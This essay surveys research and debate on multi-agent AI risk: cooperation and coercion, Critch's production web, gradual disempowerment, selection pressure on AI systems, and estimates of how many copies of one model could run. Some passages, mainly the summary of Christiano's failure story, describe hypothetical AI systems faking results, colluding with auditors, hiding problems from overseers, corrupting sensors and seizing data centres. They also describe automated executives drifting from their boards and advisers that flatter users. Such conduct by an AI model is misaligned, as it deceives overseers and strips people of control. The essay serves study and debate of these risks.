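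Hammond and colleagues say that developers nevertheless build and test their systems mostly in isolation. They think this is partly because groups of advanced agents were still rare in early 2025, and partly because researchers hadn't yet learned to make even one agent safe. They recommend testing agents with unfamiliar partners, simulating whole populations, and studying how well the results match real use. The last of these is important because an agent that cooperates in a simple laboratory game might behave differently in a market where it can lie or hire other agents.

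### Cooperation against somebody

The skills that help agents cooperate can also help them do harm. An agent that understands its partner's needs also knows what to threaten. An agent that learns to recognise honest messages also learns how to fake them, and one that can keep a promise can also carry out a threat. Dafoe and colleagues discussed these dangers at length in 2020, and added that cooperation often depends on coercion, since legal contracts work partly because courts punish people who break them.

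They still expected broad improvements in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. They thought improvements in coercion would largely cancel out, just as two chess players who both train hard gain little on each other. Improvements in cooperation add up, because each agent benefits when its partners get better at it. They also pointed to history, in which cooperation has grown from single cells to animals and from tribes to states.

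The chess argument applies only if both players train. If one developer's agents become much better at making threats than anyone else's, no matching improvement offsets the advantage, and small leads can widen quickly when progress is rapid. Dafoe and colleagues recognised that the argument is also weaker for threats of destruction than for threats that only transfer wealth. They thought deterrence would often help against threats of destruction, as it has with nuclear weapons, but a single mistake can cause deterrence to fail.

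A more practical reply is to choose what to develop first. *Cooperative AI*, an introduction for newcomers to the field, concedes that agents also need cooperative skills for deception, manipulation and extortion. But it notes that people outside the field are developing these skills anyway. The field's job is then to advance the abilities that favour cooperation faster than those that favour coercion, an approach called differential progress.

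Dafoe and colleagues suggested a few tools for cooperation that may be safer than others. Ordinary conversation is fairly safe, because an agent can ignore a channel that isn't useful to it. A contract that takes effect only when every party signs seems safer than a device that lets one agent bind itself alone. In their version of Chicken, a driver who visibly locks the steering wheel gets 1.5 and leaves the other with 0.5, although each would get 1 if both swerved. If both drivers lock their wheels, they crash and get 0. A contract that needs both signatures can't produce either of these results unless both drivers want it.

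Nobody has yet shown how far this kind of selection can go, and the Cooperative AI Foundation lists this among the questions it wants researchers to answer. The foundation has also funded Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, to measure the coercive abilities of AI systems. It acknowledges that some of these abilities, such as making commitments credible, are also essential for cooperation.

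A contract that requires everyone's signature protects only those who sign it. The two fishing companies could use the same contract to protect the fish or to fix the price of fish, and their customers would have no say in either. Drexler's plan to have AI systems check one another has the same problem. Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score partly because he feared that machines could become so much better and faster at cooperating with one another that they would gradually exclude people. He later illustrated this danger in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* with a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly among themselves.

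## Multipolar failure and robust agent-agnostic processes

When Critch scored research areas in 2020, he gave no concrete story of how humanity might go extinct in a world of many AI systems. The next year, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* described several. In each story, the disaster results from a process rather than from any single person, company or machine. Critch called it a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), meaning one that tends to end the same way whichever agents carry out its steps.

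Critch illustrates these processes with a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is also agent-agnostic, because the people choosing the route can swap places with those following them without changing where the group ends up. Someone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere. Critch thought that, similarly, aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might not stop a dangerous process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions that sustain it.

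### The production web

Critch's main story goes like this:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management software, which studies a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly.
2. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, which pushes the rest to automate too.
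3. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction, materials and utilities, trade more and more with one another because they negotiate and deliver fastest. With robot factories in the network, they need nothing from companies outside it. One of them develops engineering software that can improve the management software. Within a few years most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
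4. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would need for a useful audit. Lawsuits fail as well, because antitrust law looks for harm to consumers, who are getting plenty of goods at very low prices.
5. Board members can't tell whether the companies still serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone is sure that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut down their well-defended factories.
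6. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

Critch loosely described each company's aim as maximising production, but its real objective is whatever its software learned early in the boom, when developers trained it for productive business practices. The story requires several independent sets of goals because the companies have to compete, but they could all run copies of one trained model.

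### Changing the cast

Critch then told the story again with other actors in the main roles:

| Version | What software takes over first | How oversight fails | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers' jobs | Companies abandon the banks, so audits reveal little | Years |
| Engineering first | Programmers' jobs | The same | Years |
| Banks adapt | Managers' jobs | Banks automate too, and countries with loose rules outgrow strict ones | Years |
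| Flash economy | Bargaining between companies | Free houses and flattering news keep the public happy until it is too late | Months |

In every version, faster production replaces slower production, human institutions fail to keep up, and people lose control before they die. Critch attributed this to competitive pressure, which he described as a control loop. A thermostat is a simple control loop. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the heating comes on and returns the room to its set temperature. Similarly, if a company keeps its human managers, it loses business to its rivals, and the economy continues to automate.

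He also applied the idea to war. In his example, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. A system then malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. Everyone dies, whether the machines retaliate automatically or officers follow their public orders to retaliate. A more reliable detector would make this less likely, but so would a way for the two countries to stop relying on such threats.

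These examples show why Critch thought fixing individual agents was not enough. Developers could try to give every AI a strong preference against pushing people aside. Governments and companies could also reduce competitive pressure and cooperate more with one another. He called both approaches valuable and "arguably necessary", but thought researchers concerned with extinction gave the second too little technical attention. He also pointed out that some RAAPs protect people, and endorsed a proposal for a market in which regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

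Critch credited several earlier writers. In 2016 Scott Alexander described an "ascended economy", a network of companies that runs without people and gradually comes to disregard their values. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe wrote about "structural risk", meaning danger that comes from the situation actors are in, such as deep distrust between two armed states, rather than from a faulty machine or a malicious user. Critch added that different actors can fill each role without changing the result. A 2025 argument extended the concern to states and culture.

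### How quickly caution could lose

Critch didn't calculate how fast automated companies would displace the others. The following figures are invented, and they only illustrate what the mechanism depends on. Suppose cautious firms, which keep people in charge, produce 90 percent of output and grow by 3 percent a year. Automated firms produce the other 10 percent and grow at a rate g. The cautious firms start out nine times as large, so the automated firms draw level after

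t = ln 9 / ln((1 + g) / 1.03) years

This takes about 33 years if g is 10 percent and about 9 years if g is 30 percent. Nobody has to attack anyone or even intend to win, but the growth gap has to last for the whole period without governments taxing or regulating it away.

The calculation also assumes that no cautious firm changes its policy, whereas in Critch's story most of them do. Suppose that each year, firms accounting for 5 percent of the cautious group's output automate and then grow at the faster rate. Even if that rate is only 10 percent, the automated firms catch up in a little over eight years instead of 33. Imitation has as much effect here as tripling the automated firms' growth rate.

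The automated firms catching up with the cautious ones would still fall far short of a disaster. Over the 33 years in the slower case, the cautious firms' own output grows to about 2.7 times its original size, so the people they serve could be much richer. To harm those people, the automated firms must also take something they need, such as land or political influence. The last step of the production web, in which machines use up the air and water, needs a separate explanation.

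### Would an aligned company do this?

Christiano questioned Critch about that last step in the comments. He agreed that an aligned company would automate fully, join the network of trade and produce about as efficiently as it could. But it would do so to benefit its shareholders, and he asked when it would start using its resources against them. He argued that an aligned chief executive, human or machine, would warn the board, and that if food or oxygen ran short, the company would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity. The companies in the story do none of this, so Christiano concluded that they are misaligned in the ordinary sense. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, agreed.

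Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that competition can wear it away. At first an automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the meetings keep its decisions close to what the board wants. But they also slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them, even if it warns that its decisions will then suit them less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, and none manages to negotiate an agreement. Critch warned against treating almost perfect alignment as perfect, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. (That comparison is apt only if small errors accumulate, and a company can correct many of its mistakes.)

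Christiano considered this executive a central example of misalignment. It keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting further from what the board really wants, which is what alignment research tries to prevent. A system that takes its owners' property and returns it only when they check every day is itself at fault.

They also disagreed about how much a company gains by disregarding people, which Christiano thought was very little. He imagined an economy in which the average owner reinvests 99 percent of income and one owner reinvests only 95 percent, leaving more to spend on human purposes. He estimated that this owner's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If growth is simply proportional to saving, it would fall by only about a third.) With a handicap of this size, the cautious firms in the growth example would grow at about 9.6 percent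 and the automated firms at 10 percent, so the automated firms would need about 600 years to catch up.

Critch accepted that supporting humans is only a small disadvantage in the long run, but he expected a larger one early on. In his example, a group within one country comes to value efficiency above everything else and makes the country more productive. A rival country feels threatened and lets a similar group grow. Christiano asked why such groups would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest now to gain influence later. This is the reasoning behind his strategy-stealing assumption.

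Critch's answer drew on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with unified values coordinate better than groups with mixed ones. The production-minded parts of the two countries might therefore cooperate better than the countries themselves do. Christiano considered a hypothetical American widget maker that freely shares its methods with Chinese rivals. It will lose to one that charges for them, so competition shouldn't favour such generosity. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. They could, but companies that care about people could make the same deal, so this doesn't explain why those companies would lose.

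Carl Shulman, a researcher who sided with Christiano, thought the story overlooked governments. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of the world's roughly $130 trillion in annual output, and China more than $14 trillion. Shulman argued that if these powers had AI advisers that didn't lie to them, the advisers would warn leaders that everyone, including them, was about to die. He thought the powers were few enough to negotiate, and noted that they already regulated companies for much weaker reasons. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match them first.

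Another commenter offered a case in which the AI advisers are honest but wrong. They are bad at bargaining, but their governments trust them because they are excellent at other things. They recommend hair-trigger threats, and a war follows too quickly for anyone to intervene. Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so much, so irreversibly, to systems that couldn't forecast the danger. The commenter's case supports Critch better than the production web does, because it doesn't require any adviser to work against its own government.

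Critch put at least a 10 percent chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology this century until people die out. He gave a takeover by a single power at most about a 3 percent chance, so he considered multipolar failure much more likely. Christiano's argument about the production web itself is stronger, since shareholders who lose everything to their own companies plainly don't have companies that do what they want. Critch's account is more useful as an explanation of why people might deploy such companies and then fail to stop them.

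### The same world as an alignment failure

In April 2021 Christiano published a similar story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which AI systems run factories, manage investments and design weapons. People soon can't follow how the systems work, so they judge them by results, such as whether shareholders get paid and whether cities survive in war games.

Some early results turn out to be fake. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to produce an impressive quarterly report. In one war game, defensive drones let the enemy take a city as long as messages from the city still look fine. People respond sensibly by penalising any system whose success later proves fake, auditing the auditors and installing many more cameras. Each correction teaches the systems to avoid anything that people would eventually notice and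 dislike.

For years this works, and people become healthier and richer. They could still shut everything down, but no country can do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. AI systems build and maintain more and more of the cameras and records. People can train one AI watchdog to reassure them and another to alarm them, but they have no way to tell which is right. Eventually the AI systems disable or corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres and permanently replace the incoming data with perfect news. They kill or stop anyone who tries to intervene.

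The many AI systems in Christiano's story have different owners and compete constantly, which helps explain why nobody stops. But Christiano said that every system in it is misaligned, because each optimizes for how things will look to people afterwards instead of for what people want. The disaster therefore doesn't come from well-meaning systems getting in each other's way. He didn't offer the story as his main forecast, since it assumes that alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected.

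Rohin Shah read both stories for his newsletter on alignment research and found them similar. He thought each story needs a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and that neither story would be very plausible if people fixed or greatly reduced either failure. Critch agreed. Shah still guessed an additional technical researcher would do more good by working on alignment, but he thought this mattered less than which problem the researcher found more interesting.

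### Natural selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued more generally that competition favours the wrong systems. His premises were that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he meant behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it, so a program that replaces a worker can be selfish.

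Hendrycks used three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin had set out for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. He expected AI to meet all three, since companies would adapt systems to different jobs, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever sells. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has more options and will generally do better.

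The first condition requires more than one AI. Hendrycks thought it more reasonable to expect many useful systems to improve and spread gradually than one to leap from incompetence to mastery of everything. He considered it highly improbable that one careful company would sell its AI so cheaply that few others built their own, leaving its researchers' good intentions to shape nearly every system. On this argument, a single trustworthy developer would remove much of the danger because nothing would compete with its systems, whereas Friendly AI treated a single dominant system as the danger to prepare for.

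The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), complained that the argument was entirely verbal and asked for a model. Even a tiny model shows where it is vulnerable. Hendrycks relied on the Price equation, which describes how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next. If copies inherit the trait exactly, it becomes

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

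Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies each system leaves, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of all systems are willing to break the law, and these leave 1.2 copies for every one the others leave. Their share rises from 50 to about 55 percent in one generation and to 86 percent in ten. If customers avoid such systems and they leave only 0.8 copies for every one the others leave, their share falls to about 10 percent in ten generations. Selection operates in both cases, and the result depends on which systems the people or machines making the copies prefer.

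The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich based their reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, on this difference. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too, but breeders have made many breeds gentle and obedient by not letting aggressive animals reproduce. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich accused Hendrycks of starting from a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild. They added that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since armies will want lethal AI just as some breeders want vicious dogs. They also agreed that the danger would be grave if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

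Designers, like breeders, can select against only the faults they detect. Boudry and Friederich argued that an AI with a motive to hide its selfishness must already be selfish. They also saw no convincing reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. Christiano's story suggests how concealment might arise without selfishness coming first. His systems learn to hide problems because people keep penalising the ones they find, although he thought it somewhat improbable that training would produce exactly that motive.

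## Gradual disempowerment: loss of influence without a takeover

In Critch's production web, automated companies eventually use up the air and water that people need. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) described a loss that could come earlier and that people could survive. They argued that as AI takes over the work that economies, states and cultures depend on, people will lose their influence over all three, even if no AI system tries to seize power. David Krueger, one of the six authors, had written ARCHES with Critch. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted *Gradual Disempowerment* as a position paper later in 2025.

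It has six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, broadly give people what they want at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People steer these systems explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
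5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. If people lose enough influence over all of them, they can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

Implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. A dictator can cancel elections but still needs soldiers, officials and farmers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Some explicit influence also depends on implicit influence. Workers can decide to strike, but a strike works only if the employer needs them back. AI that could do their jobs would weaken the strike even if striking remained legal.

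### Who earns and who spends

In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour, a share that has stayed fairly steady for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to show that the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Someone who buys a coffee depends on farmers, shippers and baristas, who supply it mostly out of self-interest, because the customer can pay. Most customers can pay because they have jobs.

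If AI did all the work, labour's share of income would fall to zero. People could still spend dividends or state benefits, so consumer spending would not have to fall too. But Kulveit and colleagues expect households to lose spending power unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale.

Competition pushes firms to automate, as in the production web, but so do less obvious pressures. Governments tax wages and regulate working conditions, but impose few comparable costs on AI. People also stop preparing for work they expect machines to do. If students avoid translation because they think it has no future, and agencies stop training beginners, skilled human translators become scarce and the prediction comes true sooner. Wages may be a poor warning sign, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from the economists Korinek and Suh, they rise at first,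 then collapse before automation is complete.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy. As an invented example, suppose consumer spending starts at 70 percent of output and grows by 3 percent a year, while total output grows by 15 percent. After 30 years, consumers spend 2.4 times as much as before, but their share of output has fallen below 3 percent. If prices have stayed level, they are better off. If AI companies have bid up the price of land and energy tenfold, consumers' spending buys only about a quarter as much of either as it did at the start.

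### States and cultures that no longer need people

Most governments rely on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies within two generations. "Rentier states" get their income from sources such as oil and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would be in a similar position. If machines also staffed its police and army, it would not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd.

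Oil revenue doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can evidently survive a change in how the state is funded. But Norway still depends on its citizens' labor, so it isn't a full test of the argument.

In the milder version, elections continue and public services may improve. Politicians still formally make the decisions, but they ask AI what laws to propose, how to write them and what existing laws mean. In the extreme version, the state treats human judgement as a security risk and removes people from important decisions.

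Culture has depended on people in a more basic way, because ideas and customs spread from person to person. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear along with them, which has limited how harmful a lasting belief can be. If AI systems can create ideas, pass them on and choose which to promote, an idea that is disastrous for people could keep spreading without them.

Kulveit and colleagues offer a small early example of a pattern passing from one model to another through public text. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, occasionally hostile personality and called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little damage, and people did most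 of the spreading because they found it entertaining, so the case doesn't show that such patterns can spread without a human audience.

### How one loss leads to another

Voters could insist that their government tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies can also influence governments and voters. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. AI companies likewise have reason to oppose regulation that would reduce their profits, and each success gives them more money to spend on the next campaign.

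Fixing the problem in one area can also move it to another. If most people live on state payments, they depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. The payments solve the economic problem only as long as the state keeps serving people, and they remove one of its reasons to do so.

Tom Davidson, who had earlier modelled takeoff speeds, asked why these links would not keep the three systems good, given that they start out fairly good. This is a serious objection because a feedback loop can strengthen whatever is already happening, including human control. The links can speed up a loss of influence, but something else has to start it. In the argument, that is mostly the replacement of human work.

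### From aligning a model to aligning an institution

Kulveit and colleagues describe the new task as harder than "merely(!) aligning a single, powerful AI system". The AI systems that approve a bank's loans, draft its lobbying letters and choose its investments may all do exactly what the bank asks, yet the bank could still drift away from what people want. The task is therefore to align the institution, or the whole set of institutions, and counting AI systems doesn't reveal much about whether that has been achieved.

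The forecast involves many running systems, but they could all be copies of one model from one developer. Some of the pressure to automate requires several competing firms or states, because those that hold back lose ground to rivals that don't. The argument about taxes and soldiers applies even without rivals, since a world government that no longer needed its citizens would have just as little reason to listen to them.

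Christiano forecast many systems but worked on aligning one. Kulveit and colleagues also change the technical problem. They call for research on "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping human values and influence in a civilisation made up of people, institutions and AI. Success means that people continue to steer that civilisation.

*Gradual Disempowerment* says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing humans from gradually losing influence to AI. Governments could require human approval for important decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax the revenue they produce. But each restriction gives up some of the value of automation, and the more value it gives up, the more people will try to get around it. A country that adopts such restrictions alone may also fall behind. The paper therefore treats them mostly as stopgaps, and suggests faster democratic procedures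 and AI delegates that argue for individual people's interests.

### Damage that accumulates

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) had already distinguished two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. On the decisive route, one superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. On the accumulative route, smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

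Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals can break into networks through household appliances. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. A society without these problems might have survived the attack, but in this one markets crash, people don't believe official information, and governments are too busy at home to prevent regional wars.

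Kasirzadeh's scenario resembles the cascade of failures in "What failure looks like", except that none of the AI systems has to seek influence. It differs more from gradual disempowerment. In Kasirzadeh's scenario institutions break down, whereas in the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, institutions may become more productive than ever while people lose their say in them. A government that watched only for signs of breakdown could miss that loss.

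Kasirzadeh considered the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She answered that the world is now far more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly. But economies and supply chains largely recovered from it, so it gives little support to the claim that a collapse today would be permanent.

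She divides her remedies the same way. She recommends central control over the most advanced AI, on the model of nuclear treaties, and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Davidson argued in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few humans in control. He called his notes very rough, but they identify a gap in the economic argument. If human labour becomes worthless, the income goes to whoever owns the capital, which is not necessarily AI. In the United States, the 60 percent of income that now pays for labour would go to capital owners, along with the 40 percent that now goes elsewhere. Those owners could all be human, though there would be far fewer of them than there are wage earners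 today.

Competition may force owners to let AI run their businesses unsupervised, but it doesn't force them to give those businesses away. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from cheap copies might reduce those wages to little more than the cost of computing. Governments could also tax the wages heavily.

Davidson then asked how the heads of the American and Chinese governments and the main AI companies would lose power. Like Carl Shulman in the dispute over the production web, he expected that if alignment is solved, truthful AI advisers would warn these leaders. He also thought the leaders could coordinate, since they were few, would deal with each other repeatedly, and could use AI to help them reach agreements. He guessed that a future in which everybody loses power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused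 by misalignment.

He also thought the world could safely wait, because a gradual problem gives people time to study it and they will later have better AI to help. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, a 2026 analysis, challenges this view by describing governments that send relief whenever a sector visibly collapses, while people's economic role continues to decline slowly. This is a scenario, not evidence that governments will behave this way, but it shows that time to respond is no use unless somebody treats the problem as urgent.

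Davidson tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of others that adapt those companies' models for particular customers. The AI systems in this scenario don't seek power, but they use more and more resources for their own purposes. Customers prefer flattering advisers to truthful ones, and companies find that truthful models make them look bad. People also adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as the belief that AI deserves to inherit the world. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely.

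### Whom the AI would serve

Kulveit replied in a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the dispute depends on what "aligned" means. He thought gradual disempowerment could still happen if "aligned" means that AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants without doing anything outrageous. If it means that AI carries out the considered wishes of all humanity, the danger disappears, along with most other problems.

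Kulveit also doubted that a few dozen people control states and large companies in the way Davidson assumed. Leaders often advance the institution's interests more than their own. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has very little say over how the government spends it. Kulveit expected an institution's AI to be loyal to the institution too. If a government's AI serves the state itself, officials may end up approving whatever it recommends. If it serves the president personally, a republic becomes something like a dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist.

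Another reader objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, a revolution removed James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they had seen what happened to kings who refused. On this reading, the history looks more like a series of takeovers than a gradual drift. Davidson asked the harder question of why leaders who saw the problem coming wouldn't simply change the AI's goals. Kulveit's reply shows that formal authority can lose its real power, but not that everyone who holds it would let this happen.

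Property raises a similar problem, since ownership has value only while a state enforces it. Davidson pointed out that this is already true. A commenter replied on Kulveit's behalf that someone who loses their savings today can still work, whereas someone who lives entirely on investments may starve if they lose them. That is a good reply, because people would no longer have a second source of income to fall back on.

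Another of the paper's authors argued that leaders might understand the danger and still accept it. Someone might accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI do as it pleases afterward. Anyone who takes such a deal gains an advantage in the meantime, which pressures more patient people to do the same. Leaders who want to stop might also fail to agree on how to share the gains, a kind of bargaining problem that cooperative AI researchers study.

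These replies make it plausible that well-informed leaders could fail to act, but they don't explain why failure would be likely when the group is small and its members stand to lose everything. Concentration of power in the hands of a few people seems the better-supported outcome, and it would also disempower most people.

### Would people put up with it?

Davidson relied on leaders to stop the process. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, asked why everyone else would be so passive. He criticised both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes matters worse but omitting feedback that would slow the process. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the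 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to limit the use of AI.

Jedlička expected societies to divide over AI. People whose jobs depend on it might defend it, while those it displaced might form a movement against it. Countries would also respond differently. The European Union's labour protections might soften the shock, and China's government might control deployment tightly, so he thought a single worldwide decline unlikely. He coined the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of powerful AI change its development, perhaps before the technology arrives. A forecast of disempowerment could then help prevent it by alarming enough people.

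The criticism of the scenarios is fair, since they contain very little politics, but it weakens the underlying argument less. Machine-breaking did not stop the mechanisation of textiles or farming, and Jedlička acknowledges that its direct effects were often short-lived. A screenwriters' strike works because studios still need writers, which is the reason Kulveit and colleagues give. Resistance is therefore most promising early, while people's work still gives them leverage. Jedlička also grants that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that a failed revolt might strengthen those already in power.

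### Measuring influence

A slow loss of influence is hard to prove or rule out without a way to measure it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and AI's share of GDP, recorded separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand the law.

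*Memetic Capture* (2026) turns the cultural part into an index with scores for production, selection, participation and diversity. The production score is

π = 1 − Σ α × A

where A is AI's share of output in one area of culture and α is the weight given to that area. If AI makes 80 percent of music and 20 percent of novels, and the two count equally, the score is 0.5. The selection score covers who decides what audiences see. Human oversight counts only if the person in charge can overrule the algorithm and does so more often than a set minimum. This would give credit to an editor who makes pointless changes, and none to one who checks carefully and finds little to correct.

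Wealth can also hide a loss of control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) requires a measure of power to distinguish steering outcomes from being lucky. An earlier measure by Turner and colleagues averages how well an agent can expect to do across many possible goals. It would give a high score to someone who gets everything they want whatever they do, which is close to the situation of a rich but relatively disempowered population. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a conceptual scale from 0 (no meaningful human influence) to 1 (strong influence). A low score doesn't show that the loss of influence is permanent, because people might still have realistic ways to recover it.

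*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some data on individuals. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. One AI model removed irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

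The most common severe problem was distortion of beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a user's delusion. It occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Problems rated moderate or severe appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software. These figures mostly describe potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. The ratings are also approximate, because although more than 95 percent fell within one level of a human rating, the scale had only four levels, and a problem that a human would rate severe could be rated moderate.

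In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was due to a change in the model, in its users, or only in which users send feedback. Users also rated these cases more favourably than the average conversation, which gives some support to Davidson's scenario where customers prefer flattery to truth.

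None of this measures influence over institutions, since a person can see the world accurately and still have no say in an automated government. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two may be connected, because people who work with AI may outcompete people who work alone, even if the results reflect the AI users' own values less well. Any such effect could be widespread, because about 60 percent of the conversations in the December sample used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

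## Many copies of one model

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 once and ran a very large number of copies of it, which handled most of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined. A copy talking to one user normally can't see what the other copies are telling other users. Friendly AI researchers pictured a single system with a single plan, while cooperative AI researchers mostly picture agents built by different people for different purposes. Neither picture describes copies of one model that differ only in their instructions and what has happened to them so far.

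### How many copies a developer could run

Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training has enough hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky put a number on this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He adapted his figures from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which used the human brain as a guide to how much computing human-level AI would need. He assumed that the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run:

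10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years

The computing used to train the model could run it for 317 million copy-years, where a copy-year is one copy running for one year. The number of copies that can run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the same hardware can run 317 million copies for the next year. If it took three months, the hardware is four times as fast and can run about 1.3 billion copies, but running them for three months takes as much computing as the training did. Karnofsky noted that several hundred million copies would be more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces and equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

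Both of Karnofsky's inputs raise the total. His running cost is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and his training figure is ten times her central estimate of what would be available in 2036. Using her running cost lowers the total to 32 million copy-years, and also using her 2036 training figure lowers it to about 3 million. Karnofsky chose his inputs to fit AI arriving around 2036. He said Cotra's central estimates would give even more copies, because they imply a later and much larger training run.

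Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions of copies can also be checked against existing models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and producing a token takes about two. The computing used to train a model of any size could therefore produce about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The same computing could run about 30,000 copies for a year at 50 tokens a second each, roughly a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. Reaching his figure would require the computing used for training to grow much faster than the computing needed to run a copy.

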